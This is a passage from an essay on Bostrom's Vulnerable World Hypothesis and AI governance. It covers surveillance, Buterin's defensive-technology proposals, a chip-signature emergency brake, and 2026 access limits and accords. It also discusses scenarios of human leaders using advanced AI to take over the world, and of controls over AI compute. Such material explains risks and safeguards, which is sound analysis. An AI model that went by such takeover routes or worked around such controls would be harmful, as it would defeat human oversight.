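His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set one off with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have discovered it too. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass either. People are safe from home-made nuclear bombs because, by luck, real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The energy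 itself is cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity equivalent to a thousand tonnes of TNT would cost roughly $50,000.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone abhors, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

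If a billion people have the means to carry out a devastating attack and one in a million is willing, there are 1,000 attackers. If each killed 100,000 people, 100 million would die. If police had a 99.9% chance of stopping each attacker, one would still get through on average, and the police would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, they would need a 99.999% chance of stopping each one. But if only 100,000 people had the means, the expected number of attackers would be 0.1, and there would be about a 90% chance of having none. Limiting access to a dangerous tool can therefore reduce the risk as much as extremely good policing.

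Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause a catastrophe, though nobody has measured this. Those who are willing may also lack the competence. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons, but its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed fewer than 20 people. This is only partly reassuring, because a superintelligence could supply the missing competence.

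Reducing the number of people with murderous motives would help surprisingly little. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. With 1,000 attackers, the chance of devastation is log₁₀(1,000)/5, or 60%. With 500, it is log₁₀(500)/5, or 54%. Halving the number of attackers therefore cuts the risk by only a tenth, which is at the upper end of Bostrom's estimate of 5% to 10%.

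Governments can cause catastrophes too. If a new weapon let whichever country struck first win safely, rival countries might attack out of fear of each other. Watching citizens does little to prevent that. Bostrom even thinks better social control may have made wars between states worse, since modern states used it to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Millions of ordinary people can also do great damage together, as with climate change, and a well-intended experiment might go wrong.

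### Preventive policing and its dangers

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, stopping crimes before they happen, and governing the world effectively. He doubts that the first two would do enough. A general solution would therefore need both preventive policing, to stop individuals, and global governance, to stop states and make sure each polices its own people. A country that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would endanger everyone else, much as a failed state does when it shelters terrorists.

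Bostrom describes what such policing might look like in a scenario called the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI interprets the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output.

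Even a very accurate system would flag far more innocent people than attackers. With 1,000 attackers among a billion people, a system that flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would produce a million false alarms, or 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom suggests that if a few great cities were destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To meet that ratio, the system could flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

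Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He doesn't say whether the benefits of surveillance or world government would outweigh the harm. He accepts that they could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, people might never be allowed to try an alternative. Even a surveillance system that nobody had switched on would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and revealing only the information needed for each decision.

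Bostrom argues against waiting for a particular danger to appear before building a surveillance system, because the system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new discovery within a week of its publication. States can also be slow to act on a danger they all recognise. The Cold War powers knew that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet after decades of effort they had disarmed only a little.

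As discussed earlier, Caplan guessed that the chance of a very long-lasting world tyranny would be 25% if only one country remained, and 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall. Someone who accepted these rough figures, and thought the tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, should support a world government only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least about 25 percentage points. Someone who thought extinction ten times worse than the tyranny would need a reduction of only about 2.5 points.

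Narrower measures would restrict freedom much less. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of everyone being able to buy a machine to do it at home. This would give somebody power over access to one technology, but not over the rest of people's lives. But it wouldn't help against a weapon made from things everybody already has.

### Defences that anyone can use

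Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts an important part of Bostrom's argument. He expects that where attack is easy, either catastrophe follows or somebody takes power as a protector and never gives it up. But he thinks people can change how easy attack is. His 2023 essay on techno-optimism proposed "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that protect people, especially those that don't give more power to a central authority. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) develops the idea and answers some critics.

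His most concrete examples are in biology. He imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry testers that can detect the virus after a software update. Hospitals around the world can make a vaccine from openly published instructions. Most people do little, but 60% wear masks when their tester beeps and stay at home when they are ill, and the epidemic dies out.

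Some invented figures illustrate how this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters halve this to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that cut their own transmission by 70%, the average falls by another 42%, to 0.87. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would produce about 25 new cases, compared with nearly 6 million without these measures. Neither measure requires monitoring what people do, and the filters work whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

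In computing, he recommends formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification, and sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't damage the rest of the machine. To counter false information, he favours Community Notes, the system on the social network X that adds a correction to a post when people who usually disagree find the correction helpful. He also likes prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Neither requires a government to decide what is true.

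Buterin argues that a central authority may be the source of danger. He points out that governments funded research into making viruses more dangerous, and suggests that this research may have caused the Covid pandemic, whose origin remains disputed. He also criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. He thinks that if a superintelligence caused a disaster, a military would most likely be responsible, and governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

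But someone has to pay for defence, and a person who buys an air filter for a waiting room protects many others who pay nothing. Buterin has helped develop quadratic funding, which distributes a shared fund without a planner choosing the projects. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. One person who gives $100 brings a project $100, while 100 people who give $1 each bring it (100 × √1)² = $10,000, if the fund is large enough. This rewards broad support, but it can turn into a popularity contest and tempt people to create fake donors. Private investors have also shown some interest. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by Buterin's first essay.

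The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may be too little time. Filtering the air in the world's buildings could take decades, while superintelligence might arrive within a few years. He therefore considers two stronger measures. One is legal liability for damage done with AI. This might extend to the owners of computers that an AI hacks and uses in an attack, which would give everyone a reason to secure their machines.

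The other is an emergency brake, for use if liability isn't enough. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. By refusing to sign, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The signatures would apply to all the chips or none, so nobody could exempt an army. Consumer laptops wouldn't need signatures, though Buterin admits that within about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

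So even a leading advocate of decentralised defence would consider an emergency brake controlled by three institutions. This power is much narrower than the Panopticon's, because the institutions couldn't read anyone's messages or switch off only their opponents' machines. But since all three must sign, any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI, or threaten to do so to win some other dispute. If each body independently missed one signature in 1,000, there would also be about a 14% chance of an accidental shutdown every year.

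### Safety without tyranny

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, doubts that defence can always work. He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover some eventually under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. Many recipes would fail if the right defence came first, just as a virus can't spread through a population that is already immune. But some might be "dominant", meaning no plausible defence would work against them. The only protection then would be to stop people from discovering or using them.

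He wants societies to develop protective technology faster than dangerous technology "while preserving liberal values". He thinks markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, lost its customers after a series of crashes, and its competitors learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on everyone. Manufacturers replaced the poisonous ammonia in refrigerators with chemicals called CFCs, which were safer for owners but damaged the ozone layer.

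Governments phased out CFCs through the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations ratified. This is good evidence that countries can remove a global danger without a world government. But it was a relatively easy case. Substitutes were available, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, was well placed to sell them. Countries also had little to gain from secretly using CFCs, whereas they might gain a great deal from secretly developing a decisive weapon.

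Nielsen also sketches an idea he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". An existing system called SecureDNA suggests what this might mean in practice. It checks orders sent to companies that make DNA against a list of dangerous sequences, using cryptography so that the people running it don't see the order and the customer doesn't see the list. But whoever controls the list still has power over what biologists can make, and a government could add harmless sequences to obstruct a scientist it disliked. Because the list has to stay secret, outsiders would find it hard to check.

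How much liberty people should give up depends partly on whether dominant recipes exist, and Nielsen explains why this is hard to settle. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, discovering it evidently didn't take superhuman intelligence. People who know of a convincing recipe also have good reason not to publish it. Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think one impossible until they understood the chemistry. Yet any of them could set the whole landscape alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark.

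### Fear as a route to tyranny

A danger that nobody can describe or rule out could also serve as an excuse for almost any amount of control. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made this argument in religious terms in a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. He said the Antichrist, the tyrant of Christian prophecy, would take over the world by constantly talking about Armageddon and the need to regulate technology. Thiel thinks people worry too much about new technology and too little about the world government they might accept for protection from it.

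The argument doesn't depend on the theology, because rulers benefit from exaggerating dangers that justify giving them more power, and they can take credit for any disaster that doesn't happen. They are also often slow to give up emergency powers. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, but only after Edward Snowden leaked the programme's existence to the press.

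But somebody's reasons for raising an alarm don't show whether the danger is real. Fear also produced the Montreal Protocol and the treaties that limit nuclear weapons, and neither led to tyranny. A government that ignored a real danger might end up with more control than one that prepared, because frightened people will accept almost anything after an attack that kills millions. Bostrom makes a similar point when he says that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one during a crisis. (Douthat also pointed out in the interview that Thiel himself invests in surveillance and military technology. This doesn't refute his argument, but it does suggest that a tyrant wouldn't need to oppose technology.)

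Thiel's warning is most useful for judging particular proposals. A power is safer if it covers a specific danger, if it ends on a fixed date unless a parliament renews it, and if outsiders can see how officials have used it. The phone-records programme lacked this last safeguard for years.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide who could use an AI system it considered dangerous. The company said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), by the news site Axios, only a small group of testers would get its full hacking capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, though OpenAI plans to widen access gradually.

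The earlier arithmetic supports this decision. About a billion people use OpenAI's products, so if one in a million wanted to do enormous damage, that would be 1,000 people. A group of 1,000 carefully chosen testers would probably include none. But the decision also lets a private company choose who can use some of the best tools for finding flaws in the world's software. OpenAI wrote the safety rules, applied them and picked the testers. Competitors limit its power somewhat, and governments could intervene. Ordinary people keep a very capable assistant, but a technician at a small hospital who wants to test its defences has to rely on weaker tools or on somebody OpenAI trusts. The restriction also works only for a limited time, because open-weight models have recently been some months behind in hacking.

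Amodei proposed a broader form of restraint in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators give outsiders some knowledge of what a company is doing, so this step could limit power rather than concentrate it, as long as the company can't dismiss evaluators who report bad news.

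An agreement on pace would do more to centralise power. A few companies would decide together how quickly everyone else received better AI, and companies that limit supply together can also keep prices high. Competition authorities would be the natural check, but a strict authority might forbid the agreement. People would keep the AI they already had but would have no vote on when better AI arrived. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, so the agreement might not cover every leading developer.

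On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

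As written, the accord therefore centralises very little, but it could give the president influence over the companies without any law governing how he uses it. Anthropic signed four days after an appeals court upheld the government's right to label it a supply-chain risk, so the companies knew that the administration had other ways to punish them. Auditors and board members may restrain the companies but can't restrain the White House. The accord leaves people free to use AI as before, but gives them no way to hold a company to its promises.

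Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). Depending on what powers the force receives, this appointment could centralise power much more than the accord. The same official would supervise the country's spy agencies and its dealings with the companies whose AI could make those agencies far more powerful. Congress can question him and control his budget, and courts can stop unlawful acts if they find out about them. But the president can dismiss him at any time, so he would find it hard to refuse an improper order. Individuals would depend on existing privacy law for protection.

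The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the US government announced on 25 September after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Another exchange is due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). This slightly narrows the gap in global governance that worries Bostrom. The governments can tell each other that an attack by an AI system was an accident, which might prevent a war, but neither has given anybody the power to overrule it. Each is the main check on the other. Their own citizens and all other countries take no part in the talks, and keep whatever freedoms they had before.

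None of these measures had stopped the race by November, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were level on Epoch AI's index.

### One project or several?

Some people would go much further and replace the competing companies with a single project in which many countries develop the most advanced AI together. A leading developer today may have to choose between releasing an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Bostrom gives this as a real example of how competition can push people into risks that none of them wants. A single project could take its time and would have only one set of secrets to protect.

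Having several projects instead of one raises the risk of accidents but lowers the risk of tyranny. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. With one project, the risk is 5%. With five independent projects, the total risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If competition makes them more careless and raises each project's risk to 8%, the total is about 34%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a project's leaders would try to take over the world. With one project, nobody is in a position to stop them. With five equal projects, they might need at least three of the five on their side, and the chance that the leaders of three or more would independently want to try is less than 1%.

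These probabilities are invented, and the second calculation fails if the projects aren't independent. Five companies in one country could all take orders from the same president. One of them might get so far ahead that the others could no longer stop it. A single project could also have some checks, for instance if its members kept the chips in different countries and several governments had to approve each new model.

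Hadshar and Davidson considered a smaller version of the question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found it unclear whether merging the Western companies' efforts would make the race with China better or worse. A merged project might pull further ahead, but China might respond by trying harder. The merged project might have better security, but it would attract more determined spies. They concluded that centralisation was probably a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. An international project that included China would do more to end the race, but if it became corrupt, no rival would be left to oppose it.

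*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats new weapons and AI-enabled autocracy as dangers that the world has to deal with together. It recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one government to seize everything. However, by Bostrom's arithmetic, wide access to the most advanced AI is dangerous, so it would probably have to exclude some capabilities, as OpenAI did with Astra.

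### Too strong a state or too weak

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, explains why avoiding one of these dangers can lead to the other. It builds on the "narrow corridor" described by Acemoglu and his fellow economist James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state is strong enough to enforce laws and protect people, and society is strong enough to control the state. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan", while one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan", which leaves people at the mercy of whoever is strongest locally.

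Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that used AI to watch people and automate its officials' decisions could become despotic. But if companies, criminals and private groups gained capabilities faster than the government did, the government might no longer be able to enforce its laws or protect anyone, and people would have little reason to obey it. This could happen to a slow government even if nobody attacked it, for instance if AI agents filed millions of complaints and applications that its officials had no time to read.

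A weak state can also turn into a despotic one, so refusing all central power in the name of freedom could lead to more of that power later. In the irrigation valley described earlier, suppose cheap drones let any household destroy a neighbour's crops. The warden can't stop this, so the households hire armed guards and begin to fight each other. After a bad year, they might gladly accept a new warden who watches every field and answers to nobody. A warden who could have stopped the drones at the start, under rules the households had agreed to, would have threatened them much less.

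The three authors want governments to adopt AI while keeping people in charge of important decisions. This would help keep the state from being too weak, since a government that can't understand or use AI can hardly regulate it. Society's capacity also has to grow to keep the state from becoming too strong. Courts, journalists and opposition parties would need AI good enough to examine what the government's AI was doing, and they would need to get it from a supplier the government couldn't threaten.

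In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose dividing power among four parties: the people, the state, companies and AI systems. They count some AI systems as a separate party because these already make important decisions with little human involvement, not because they might be conscious. Each party would be able to check the others, much as the branches and levels of a federal government do. This could keep any one of them from controlling all the defences against catastrophe. The arrangement would be less reliable if a company trained the AI systems meant to check it. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy with institutions that can already share power.

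Shared authority is usually slower than central command, which matters if AI speeds up events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of 13 days. Leaders with so little time might skip the courts and committees meant to restrain them. Countries can decide in advance who may order an emergency shutdown, how long it can last, and who can cancel it. Bostrom argues that a surveillance system has to exist before the danger it is meant to stop. Limits on emergency powers also have to be in place beforehand, because a government that had just used those powers to save millions of lives would be very hard to refuse.
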